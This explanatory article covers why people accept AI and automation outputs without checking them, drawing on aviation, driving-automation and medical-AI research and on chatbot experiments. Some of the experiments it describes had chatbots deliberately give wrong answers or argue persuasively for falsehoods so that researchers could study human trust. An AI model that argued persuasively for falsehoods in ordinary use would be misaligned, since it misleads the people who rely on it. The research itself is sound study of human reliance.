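# Why people accept AI outputs without checking them, and the harm this has caused in driving and medicine

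## What does it mean to rely too much on an AI system?

Relying too much on an AI system means accepting its output when it is wrong, or leaving it a task it was not designed for. Psychologists and engineers first studied the problem in aircraft cockpits. It now also concerns drivers of cars that can steer themselves, and patients whose doctors use software to read scans and draft notes. People have little reason to check a system that is right nearly every time, so they miss its few errors.

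In a hypothetical case, an AI assistant in the prescribing software on a children's ward proposes a dose of morphine for a six-year-old girl. It has treated her weight of 44 pounds as 44 kilograms, so the dose is more than twice what she should get. The doctor has accepted the assistant's proposals for months without finding a mistake, and she signs this one too, although the girl plainly weighs much less than 44 kilograms. That night, the girl's breathing slows dangerously.

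The doctor over-relied on the system. Rejecting a correct dose would have been under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

| | The person follows the system | The person overrides the system |
|---|---|---|
| The system is right | Appropriate reliance: the doctor signs for a correct dose | Under-reliance: the doctor replaces a correct dose with a wrong one |
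| The system is wrong | Over-reliance: the doctor signs for the double dose | Appropriate reliance: the doctor spots the double dose and corrects it |

Nobody can both accept right advice and reject wrong advice by habit alone. If a system is right 94 times in 100, a person who accepts everything gets 94 good results and over-relies six times. That may still give better results than the person's own judgement. But Raees and Papangelis would call it mere compliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), their review of 22 experiments on people deciding with AI advice. On the definition they favour, people rely appropriately only if they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

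The grid also leaves out what the person would have decided alone. Suppose the doctor, working by hand, would have confused pounds and kilograms herself. Her signature still lands in the over-reliance cell, yet the software changed nothing. To pull such cases apart, 20 of the 22 experiments had participants commit to an answer, then see the advice, then revise if they wished. (The same order can serve as a safeguard. Designers call it cognitive forcing when a system makes people think before they accept an output, for example by giving their own answer first.)

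If researchers record a person's answer before showing the AI's advice, they can compute two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where the person began wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those where the person began right and the advice was wrong. For example, a radiologist who reads ten scans correctly, then sees wrong advice on all ten, scores 0.6 for self-reliance if she keeps her reading on six and switches to the wrong answer on four. Hospitals and carmakers hardly ever have a record of the first answer, so real accidents are much harder to classify than laboratory trials.

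### Misuse, disuse and trust

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on aviation and other automated workplaces. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named three problems with how people use automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because of false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how this affects the people who still work in it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so designers and managers may be partly at fault when operators rely on automation too much or too little.

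In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See traced misuse and disuse partly to how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do, which they call calibration, following earlier research. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. In their example of distrust, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit. Trust can also fail to reflect differences in how well a system works, which Lee and See call poor resolution. For example, a driver might trust a system about equally on a dry motorway, where it works well, and in a work zone, where it works badly.

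In their account, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. People often rely on systems they trust, but a busy operator may have no time to switch one on, and a hospital may require its staff to use a system they do not trust. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a questionnaire about trust whether people rely too much on a system.

### Two tendencies and two kinds of error

Automation complacency is monitoring a system too little because it has seemed dependable. Examples are a driver who reads messages while the car holds its lane and a nurse who stops checking on a patient because the bedside monitor has sounded no alarm. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a system's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement, and it can affect people who are still paying attention. A driver shows this bias when she sees a no-entry sign but turns in anyway because her navigation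 system directs her there. A doctor shows it when he notices a shadow on a scan but disregards it because the software has rated the scan normal.

Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias separately. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model based on attention. They found that complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

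Relying too much on a system leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as the driver does when he turns past the no-entry sign and the doctor does when she signs for the double dose of morphine. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a driver fails to brake for a stopped lorry because no warning sounded, or a radiologist overlooks a tumour in a part of the image that the software left unmarked. The two kinds of error do not correspond exactly to complacency and bias, because an error of omission can come from either. The doctor who dismisses the shadow makes an error of omission even though she saw it.

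In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Skitka measured both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six that called for action, and on six others it recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students with the aid knew that it could make mistakes and that the other instruments were always accurate.

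Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which it gave no prompt, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 in 100 against 84, because they did better on ordinary events and the aid rarely failed.

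These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81 per cent of events when it caught 94. In Lee and See's terms they leaned towards distrust, but they still over-relied on it. Students at a screen have little to lose, so the exact rates may not apply to pilots or surgeons. The comparison between the groups is harder to dismiss, because both faced the same six events with the same gauges in view.

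### Levels of driving automation

What counts as over-reliance in a car depends on what the driver still has to do, which varies with the system. The usual scale has six levels and comes from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International.

| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
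|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns or intervenes for a moment at most | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drives, and supervises the system constantly |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Watches the road constantly and takes over when needed |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives within set conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
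| 4 | High driving automation | Drives within set conditions | Rides |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives everywhere | Rides |

The difference between Level 2 and Level 4 matters most for over-reliance. At Level 2, you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", according to the SAE chart that the public education group PAVE (2026) reprints for consumers. At Level 4, also called driverless operation, the system needs no human to supervise it or take over, but it works only within limits. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes these as "limited service areas". In *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, Božović (2026) uses Waymo's robotaxis to explain Level 4.

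A good Level 2 system can feel much like Level 4 to the driver. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, still classes it as Level 2. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) states that the driver must still supervise constantly, respond to hazards and take over when the automation fails. The car enforces this with a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors to judge whether drivers are paying attention and warns them if they are not. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze and head position, and the system warns drivers who look away from the road for more than five continuous seconds.

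A system can fail to protect its driver even when it is working as designed. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in that Ford does not slow for a stationary vehicle, even one that the sensors have detected. Ford designed it this way to prevent sudden braking when the sensors mistake road signs or bridges for cars. The owner's manual warns that the system is not a substitute for a collision avoidance system, but the NTSB noted that the manual does not specifically mention this limit. A driver could use the car for months without encountering the limit.

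SAE assigns roles by design, whatever people actually do. A driver who stops watching the road "still has the role of driver", in SAE's words, while neglecting it. Over-reliance in a Level 2 car therefore often amounts to behaving like a passenger at Level 4. An actual passenger in a driverless taxi cannot over-rely in this way, because nobody has asked her to watch. (A test driver whom a company employs to supervise a prototype is in a different position.)

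The level also depends on which feature is switched on, so one car can change level during a trip. Marketing blurs the scale further. *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) reports that carmakers are now concentrating on "Level 2+" systems that mimic Level 3 performance. SAE has no such level, and drivers using these systems have the same duties as at Level 2.

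### Kinds of medical AI

Medicine has no equivalent scale. Different kinds of medical AI vary most in how much time, effort and skill it takes to check whether an output is correct.

Image-reading software marks suspected tumours, fractures or bleeding on a scan, or gives the whole scan a score. A trained reader can check the output quickly because the scan is on the same screen. Readers can't do this if they were never trained, or if they have lost the skill through long use of the software, a loss researchers call deskilling.

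Alert systems run in the background of the patient record and warn staff of problems such as a dangerous drug combination or the early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff can check an alert by examining the patient, but when no alert comes, they have no prompt to check and can miss a problem that the system also missed. This is an error of omission. Frequent false alarms have the opposite effect, making staff more likely to ignore the system, which is known as disuse.

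Both kinds are clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician a finding, warning, diagnosis or recommendation about a patient. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can also do this when a doctor describes a case and asks for a diagnosis. Its output is fluent text, often with reasons, and checking it may mean consulting a guideline or a research paper. Patients ask the same chatbots questions at home, with no clinician involved and usually without the training to judge the answer.

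Note-taking tools, or AI scribes, record a consultation and draft the entry for the patient's file. They don't make recommendations, so they don't count as decision support, but a wrong entry can do similar damage later. If the draft lists a drug the patient never took, the next doctor will probably read it as fact. The clinician who was in the room can easily check the draft while they still remember the conversation, but a month later checking it may be close to impossible.

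### When a harm counts as over-reliance

People crash cars and misdiagnose patients without any help from AI, and they will also do so while an AI system happens to be running. Before putting a harm down to over-reliance, one needs to establish four things:

1. The system erred or reached its limit.
2. The person could have noticed, with the information, time and skill available.
3. The person did not check.
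4. Harm followed, and a check would probably have prevented it.

The morphine case counts as harm from relying too much on an AI system. The girl's size showed that the dose was wrong, but the doctor signed without looking into it, and the overdose slowed her breathing. The case would not count if the dose had been correct and the girl unusually sensitive to morphine, because the software would not have contributed to the harm. A crash does not count if the pedestrian stepped out half a second before impact, because even an attentive driver could not have reacted in time. A doctor who works through the evidence and honestly reaches the same wrong diagnosis as the software has made a different kind of mistake. Checking here means weighing the output against other evidence, so the driver who sees the no-entry sign and turns in anyway has not checked.

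In practice, the second and third conditions are the hardest to establish. Hindsight makes almost any error look easy to spot, so better evidence comes from what other people did in the same position. In two fatal crashes in 2024, for example, the car ahead steered around the stopped vehicles moments before a Ford on BlueCruise hit them. Establishing whether someone was paying enough attention to check usually requires a gaze camera, a software log or a frank witness, and many accidents have none of these.

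The test does not require over-reliance to be the only cause. A driver may have been drunk as well as inattentive, and the system may have had a limit that its maker never explained. Meeting all four conditions also does not establish who is to blame, since what Parasuraman and Riley call "abuse" can contribute to the user's lapse. If the evidence does not show whether one of the conditions was met, over-reliance should be recorded only as a possible explanation of the harm.

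## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

Checking an output takes effort, and when a system is usually right, the check rarely finds an error. It is therefore sensible to skip some checks, and nobody reworks every sum in a spreadsheet by hand. But people also skip checks they should make. Some of these lapses happen because checking takes effort, and others because of the way attention works or a feeling that the machine or a colleague is already checking for errors.

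### When is a check worth making?

Checking pays when the loss it prevents on average is greater than its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that a check catches the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the effort of checking.

A clerk uses software that reads the amounts off invoices. A wrong amount costs the firm £200 to correct, a check costs £1 of her time, and she catches eight errors in ten when she checks. If the software misreads 5 invoices in 100, a check saves £8 on average (0.05 × 0.8 × £200), so she should check them all. If it misreads one in 1,000, a check saves only 16p on average, so she is right to let the invoices through. She breaks even at an error rate of about 0.6 per cent (£1 ÷ (0.8 × £200)).

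The loss from a wrong drug dose is so much larger than the loss from a wrong invoice that checking is worthwhile even when errors are very rare. People can also underestimate L by counting only their own losses. The clerk spends her own time checking an invoice, but the firm bears the loss if she skips the check and the invoice is wrong.

People stop doing difficult checks first, because difficulty raises c and usually lowers d. Someone without the right skills may check carefully and still miss an error. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and compared them with older research, which found that undue trust became more likely as outputs became harder to verify. In one of the 35 studies, Kupfer and colleagues had people select job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. People who reviewed the AI's recommendations more thoroughly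 made more accurate decisions. Heavily condensed dashboards led people to check less, but their decisions did not get worse.

A chatbot can answer questions on subjects its user knows nothing about. Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, gives the example of an office worker who asks an AI assistant whether a contract clause is enforceable, skims the confident answer and sends an email based on it. He doesn't know the law, so he judges the answer by how it is written. Stein offers no data, but a test of four LLMs points to a related problem. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, showed the models correlations too weak to establish cause and effect. When the prompt called for academic scrutiny, the models warned about the weak evidence in at least 91.7 per cent of their answers. When it asked for practical advice on the same evidence, no model did so in more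 than 18.3 per cent. Okumura did not test users, but people who ask for advice probably get fewer hints that they should check it.

### How trust outgrows the evidence

Users seldom know p, the probability that the system is wrong, so they estimate it from experience. Their estimate tends to drift downwards, mainly because people who don't check rarely learn of the errors they let through.

Suppose a system gets 5 per cent of its outputs wrong, and its user checks 5 per cent of them and catches 80 per cent of the errors in those she checks. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong. She checks 50 of the 1,000 outputs, of which two or three are wrong, and finds two errors. It seems to her that the system has made two mistakes in 1,000, an error rate of 0.2 per cent. Dividing the two errors by the 50 outputs she checked would give 4 per cent, which is close to the true rate. If she goes by her general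 impression instead, she has a reason to check less, and then she will find fewer errors.

Rare errors can also mislead diligent users. If a system is wrong once in 100 times, about 60 per cent of new users would get no errors in their first 50 outputs, so even careful checking would find nothing wrong. A good record can also become irrelevant when the maker updates the system or someone uses it on unfamiliar cases.

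First impressions also affect how much people rely on a system. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than people who saw its weaknesses first, though the second group underestimated what it could do. Another study in their review, by Duan and colleagues, found that people carry trust over from one AI system to the next, which they rarely do between human colleagues. A user's estimate of p may therefore come partly from experience with a different product.

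Seeing a system fail can lead people to start checking it again. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that an aid's failures affected people's later behaviour more strongly than its successes did. But people have to notice the failure, and someone who has stopped checking may not.

Misplaced trust does not fully explain why people stop checking. The students in Skitka's flight simulator underestimated how reliable their aid was, and so overestimated p, yet they still relied on it too much. So little was at stake that the rule might have excused them from checking, but a belief that the aid was nearly perfect cannot be why they stopped.

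### Can a more accurate system do more harm?

More errors can get through after a system improves if its users cut back their checking faster than its error rate falls. The number of errors that get through is the number the system makes multiplied by (1 − s × d), where s is the share of outputs that people check and d is the share of errors they catch in those outputs. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs when d is 80 per cent.

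| System | Errors made | Share of outputs checked | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% errors | 100 | 90% | 72 | 28 |
| 5% errors | 50 | 5% | 2 | 48 |
| 1% errors | 10 | 5% | 0.4 | 9.6 |

If a hospital replaces the system with a 10 per cent error rate with the one with a 5 per cent error rate, and staff now check only one output in 20, 48 errors reach patients instead of 28. With the 1 per cent system and the same level of checking, 9.6 errors reach patients. At that level of checking, the new system's error rate must be below about 2.9 per cent for fewer errors to reach patients than under the old system. A more accurate system can therefore reduce or increase total harm, depending on how much less staff check.

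These figures are illustrative and assume that people choose what to check at random. A nurse who checks the 5 per cent of doses that look oddest will catch more than two errors. The table also counts all errors as equally harmful. If the better system no longer makes the trivial mistakes but still makes the dangerous ones, counting errors makes it look safer than it is.

### Where attention goes

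*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* proposes a model in which manual tasks draw people's attention away from an automated one. Manual tasks suffer immediately when neglected, but the automated task usually goes fine unwatched, so people check it less and less often and are looking elsewhere when it fails. Parasuraman and Manzey found this in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

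In Skitka's simulator, the joystick task ran throughout each trial and needed more attention than anything else on the screen. The gauges were in a different quarter of the display, and a needle stayed in the red zone for only ten seconds before it reset. A student waiting for the aid to announce events could easily miss one.

Students with the aid tracked the target no better than students without it, which does not fit this account neatly. If they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked it better. They also found the work just as difficult. The experiment shows that the aid made students less watchful, but it does not show what they did with the attention they saved.

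Romeo and Conti note that people also over-rely on automation when they have only one task, and that over-reliance is more closely related to mental load than to the number of tasks. Someone whose only task is to read a complicated output can still run out of mental capacity to check it.

### Do people fail to look, or dismiss what they see?

A person may follow a machine's wrong advice because she never looked at the evidence against it, or because she looked and trusted the machine more. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by putting the conflicting evidence directly in front of people.

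Seventy students imagined flying an airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student chose between following the computer and following the gauges 18 times, as the stated reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport varied. Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group favoured neither. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students made similar choices about a car with an on-board computer, and their average was −0.01.

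Skitka concluded that people follow wrong advice mainly because they fail to check other sources. That is plausible for the simulator, but the task in the imaginary cockpit was easy, because the students knew exactly how reliable each source was and had no other work to do. Even then, some students consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges.

Manzey and colleagues found evidence for both explanations and a third. Some people did not complete their cross-checks, and some saw the contradictory information but discounted it. Others looked at the right information without taking it in, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". We therefore cannot tell from a log of the screens a doctor opened whether she considered what was on them.

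Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of modern computerised airliners fly simulated trips with opportunities for both kinds of error. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers reminded the pilots of five other indicators that would accompany an engine fire. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they often "remembered" expected cues that had not been there. Investigators therefore have reason to be wary when a pilot or doctor recalls confirming a warning, because even a sincere memory may be mistaken.

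Believing that the machine is better does seem to matter in some settings. Romeo and Conti describe a money game in which Klingbeil and colleagues gave players advice on whether to cooperate with a partner. The advice was labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Players relied more on the advice labelled as AI, even when it contradicted what they could see of the partner's past decisions. In a study by Keding and Meissner, 150 senior executives who received AI advice on research investments overestimated its reliability, apparently because it seemed objective.

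Other people use the machine to support what they already think. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people to decide on teachers' contracts and found that they did not generally defer to the algorithm. But they were more willing to follow a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch one. Two further studies in the review also found that people favoured advice that confirmed their views. A person who accepts a wrong output for this reason may be relying more on their own prejudice than on the software.

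### Self-doubt and shared responsibility

How much people rely on a machine also depends on how good they think they are at the task. In 1992, Lee and Moray found that people tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Experts with more experience, and those who were more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI.

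By contrast, the more confident the experts were while working with the AI, the more they relied on it. Agreeing with a machine can make people feel sure of an answer without making it more likely to be right. Some knowledge of AI may have a similar effect. Horowitz and Kahn, whose study is also in Romeo and Conti's review, found that people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid it, while those with moderate knowledge over-relied on it the most. People with extensive knowledge struck the best balance.

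People also check less when they feel that catching errors is someone else's job. After the simulator trials, Skitka asked the students whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly had followed more wrong recommendations (correlation 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). Because the students answered afterwards, some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves. Mosier and colleagues found that the pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors, but telling pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect.

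Having a second person watch for problems may help less than expected, because people often put in less effort when they share a task. Psychologists call this social loafing. In earlier work that Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

To test this with automation, Skitka put 144 students in the simulator, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and the other helped watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems. Across all conditions, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to announce, and followed 3.25 of its six wrong recommendations. Pairs did no better than students working alone.

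The same experiment varied the instructions. Crews told only that they could verify the aid's recommendations followed an average of 3.84 wrong ones. The average was 3.31 for crews told that they must verify them, and 2.59 for crews also told about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Only the explanation of the errors reliably reduced this number, and it did not help crews notice events that the aid had missed. Adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation had no effect. Since this reminder came with every recommendation, forgetting to check is unlikely to explain the students' errors.

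### Does time pressure make it worse?

Evidence is mixed on whether people check less when they are in a hurry. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rice and colleagues in which people relied more on automation under time pressure, and one by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less.

In their own experiment, the 28 experts assessed 20 images without help, then again at least two weeks later with the AI's estimates in view. In each round, the experts had limited time for half the images. Time pressure did not make them more likely to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI, but when they did so under time pressure, their answers were further from the truth.

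This happened because the AI's figure pulled harder on their own. Researchers often measure such a pull as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A pathologist who first estimates 40 per cent, sees the AI suggest 60 and settles on 50 has moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. In studies of advice generally, people move only about 30 per cent of the way. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's suggestion influenced experts' final estimates nearly as much as their own first estimates did, and that its influence was greater under time pressure. Relying on the AI improved the experts' accuracy overall and partly offset the accuracy they lost to time pressure when working unaided.

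Studies may disagree partly because people were short of time at different points. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti summarise, Cao and colleagues set separate limits on how long people could study a problem before seeing the AI's answer and how long they had to decide afterwards. More time beforehand encouraged people to trust their own judgement, while less time afterwards made them rely more on the AI. The effect also depended on the task, and people resisted the AI's suggestions better on spatial reasoning problems, even in a hurry. Studies may also disagree because reading advice takes time, so someone who can answer at a glance may save time by ignoring the AI.

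### The ironies of automation

Engineers often automate a job because people are unreliable at it, and then ask a person to check that the automation works. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined this arrangement in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. Much of the remaining work is watching for rare failures, which people do badly.

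Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An automatic alarm can take over this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not watch it closely if it has worked well for a long time. Managers sometimes require operators to write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge observed that people can do this without noticing what the numbers are.

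The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) applied the same reasoning to airliners, whose computers had become so dependable that watching them was "a classic vigilance task". Fatigue made pilots worse at it. The half-hour limit does not apply directly to every use of AI. For example, a radiologist who reads one scan after another has plenty to look at, even if the software rarely makes errors.

Even an alert operator "has been given an impossible task", in Bainbridge's words. A computer can weigh more factors than she can, and do it faster, so she cannot follow each decision as the computer makes it. She can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the firm installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, her judgement is a poor basis for overruling it.

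Automation can also hide the problems the operator is there to find. If a pipe starts to leak, a controller may keep the pressure steady by pumping harder, so the reading stays normal until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She did not think more checking always helped. In one study she cites, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

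An operator who notices a failure may be out of practice at dealing with it. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency gets no such preparation, and probably faces a situation the computer could not handle. Bainbridge therefore expected the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, to require the greatest investment in training. Nearly 30 years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained.

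## Do people notice when a chatbot is wrong?

The pilots and students in the earlier experiments could compare a machine's advice with a gauge. Chatbot users often have only the answer, written fluently and accompanied by reasons. When researchers plant wrong answers in a chatbot's replies, people who consult it usually accept them. People catch more errors when they know the subject, or when someone promptly tells them whether they were right.

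### How often do people follow a wrong answer?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven questions that each suggest a tempting wrong answer. In a typical question of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost £1.10 together, the notebook costs £1 more than the pen, and people have to work out the price of the pen. Many think of 10p, but the answer is 5p.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered the questions in a laboratory, and 238 of them could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It added a short explanation to every answer.

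People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 for people without it.

The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. People without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. People with it got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong, including questions on which they did not consult it. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and right advice raised it by about 25.

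Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out their own. The experiments recorded people's answers but not how they reached them, so someone who carefully read the AI's explanation and was convinced also counts as having surrendered. People who said they trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed them less often.

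In a second experiment with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per question. They followed 72.3 per cent of the wrong answers they saw, about the same as people with no time limit (74.6 per cent).

The third experiment had 450 online participants. About half earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The table shows the share of questions that people got right.

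| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Even when they received pay and feedback, people did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback helped more, because the same people received both.

### Do people still say "I don't know"?

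In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people decline to use an answer they cannot judge. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online texts rarely mention such details, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, answered nearly all the questions incorrectly.

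In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions, while people who could ask it declined 3 per cent. Across the groups with no money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of right answers from 27.5 to 9.2 per cent. Some people must therefore have given up right answers they knew or could have worked out. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average among people with no money at stake was 29.6 out of 100 for those without the AI and 75.9 for those with it.

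A wrong guess cost these people nothing, so they had little reason to hold back. Other participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". On those terms, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above one half. One experiment reminded people of this rule at every question, with these results:

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong | Average result per question |
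|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 41% | 27% | 32% | Loss of 0.5 cents |
| With AI | 8% | 16% | 76% | Loss of 6 cents |

The last experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, much as search engines now do. People declined about as rarely as when they had to ask for it.

Participants had no warning that the AI was bad at these questions, and trusting it was not foolish if their own chatbots usually got such questions right. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the hardest one wrong but were often right on the others. Nobody has yet used this method to test whether people just as readily stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

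### Does a bad record put people off?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer questions on science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the model, GPT-4.5, to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, whether or not that answer was true.

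For some students, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it disagreed with them about a question they had felt unsure about. It persuaded 89 per cent of those who had not been told the right answers to the earlier questions, about the same as the 90 per cent persuaded by a chatbot that had been right all four times. When students learned the right answer after each conversation, the chatbot that had been wrong persuaded 61 per cent, and the one that had been right persuaded 95 per cent.

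A further experiment with 420 students ended with the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the chatbot always argued against that answer. Among students who got feedback, 67 per cent gave up the right answer when the chatbot had a perfect record, compared with 21 per cent when it had a bad one. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

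Students noticed some signs of error. In the first conversation, about a question they felt sure about, the chatbot persuaded 84 per cent of the students it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 57 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. On questions where students felt unsure, it was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Students who got no feedback also rated the always-wrong chatbot as wrong more often than the always-right one, but they followed both equally.

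Outside a laboratory, feedback is usually slower and harder to interpret. A person who changes her diet on a chatbot's advice may wait months for a result and still not know whether the advice caused it.

### Does using a chatbot make people worse at judging alone?

People who get out of practice at judging claims will find it harder to catch a chatbot's errors. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks at the MIT Media Lab. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, each person judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot (GPT-4o with web search), and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. The researchers had already removed the items the chatbot got wrong, so the study did not test whether people notice errors.

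The chatbot raised people's accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. When they judged new items alone immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The whole decline came from fake items, which people increasingly judged to be real.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline since before the study started, which suggests a lasting loss of skill. The evidence for a lasting loss is weaker. When people judged items at the start of a session, before using the chatbot, they were 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that could be due to chance. Tiredness, or a habit of relying on the chatbot that wore off between sessions, could explain the larger drop. The study also had no group that did the same task for four weeks without a chatbot. It does give some reason to doubt people's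 sense of their own progress, since roughly a quarter of the participants felt they were improving.

### What planted errors cannot show

Experiments with planted errors test whether people can spot a mistake from the answer alone. They do not measure how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use, partly because real chatbots are right much more often than the answers in these experiments. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), for example, Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.7 per cent of news questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 85.0 per cent.

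If people behaved as they did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a chatbot would improve their results whenever it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time:

(45.8 − 31.5) ÷ (71.0 − 31.5) = 0.36

People probably check a usually accurate chatbot less than one that is wrong half the time, so the true break-even point may be higher. But it would have to be much higher for a chatbot with 90 per cent accuracy to do more harm than good on such questions.

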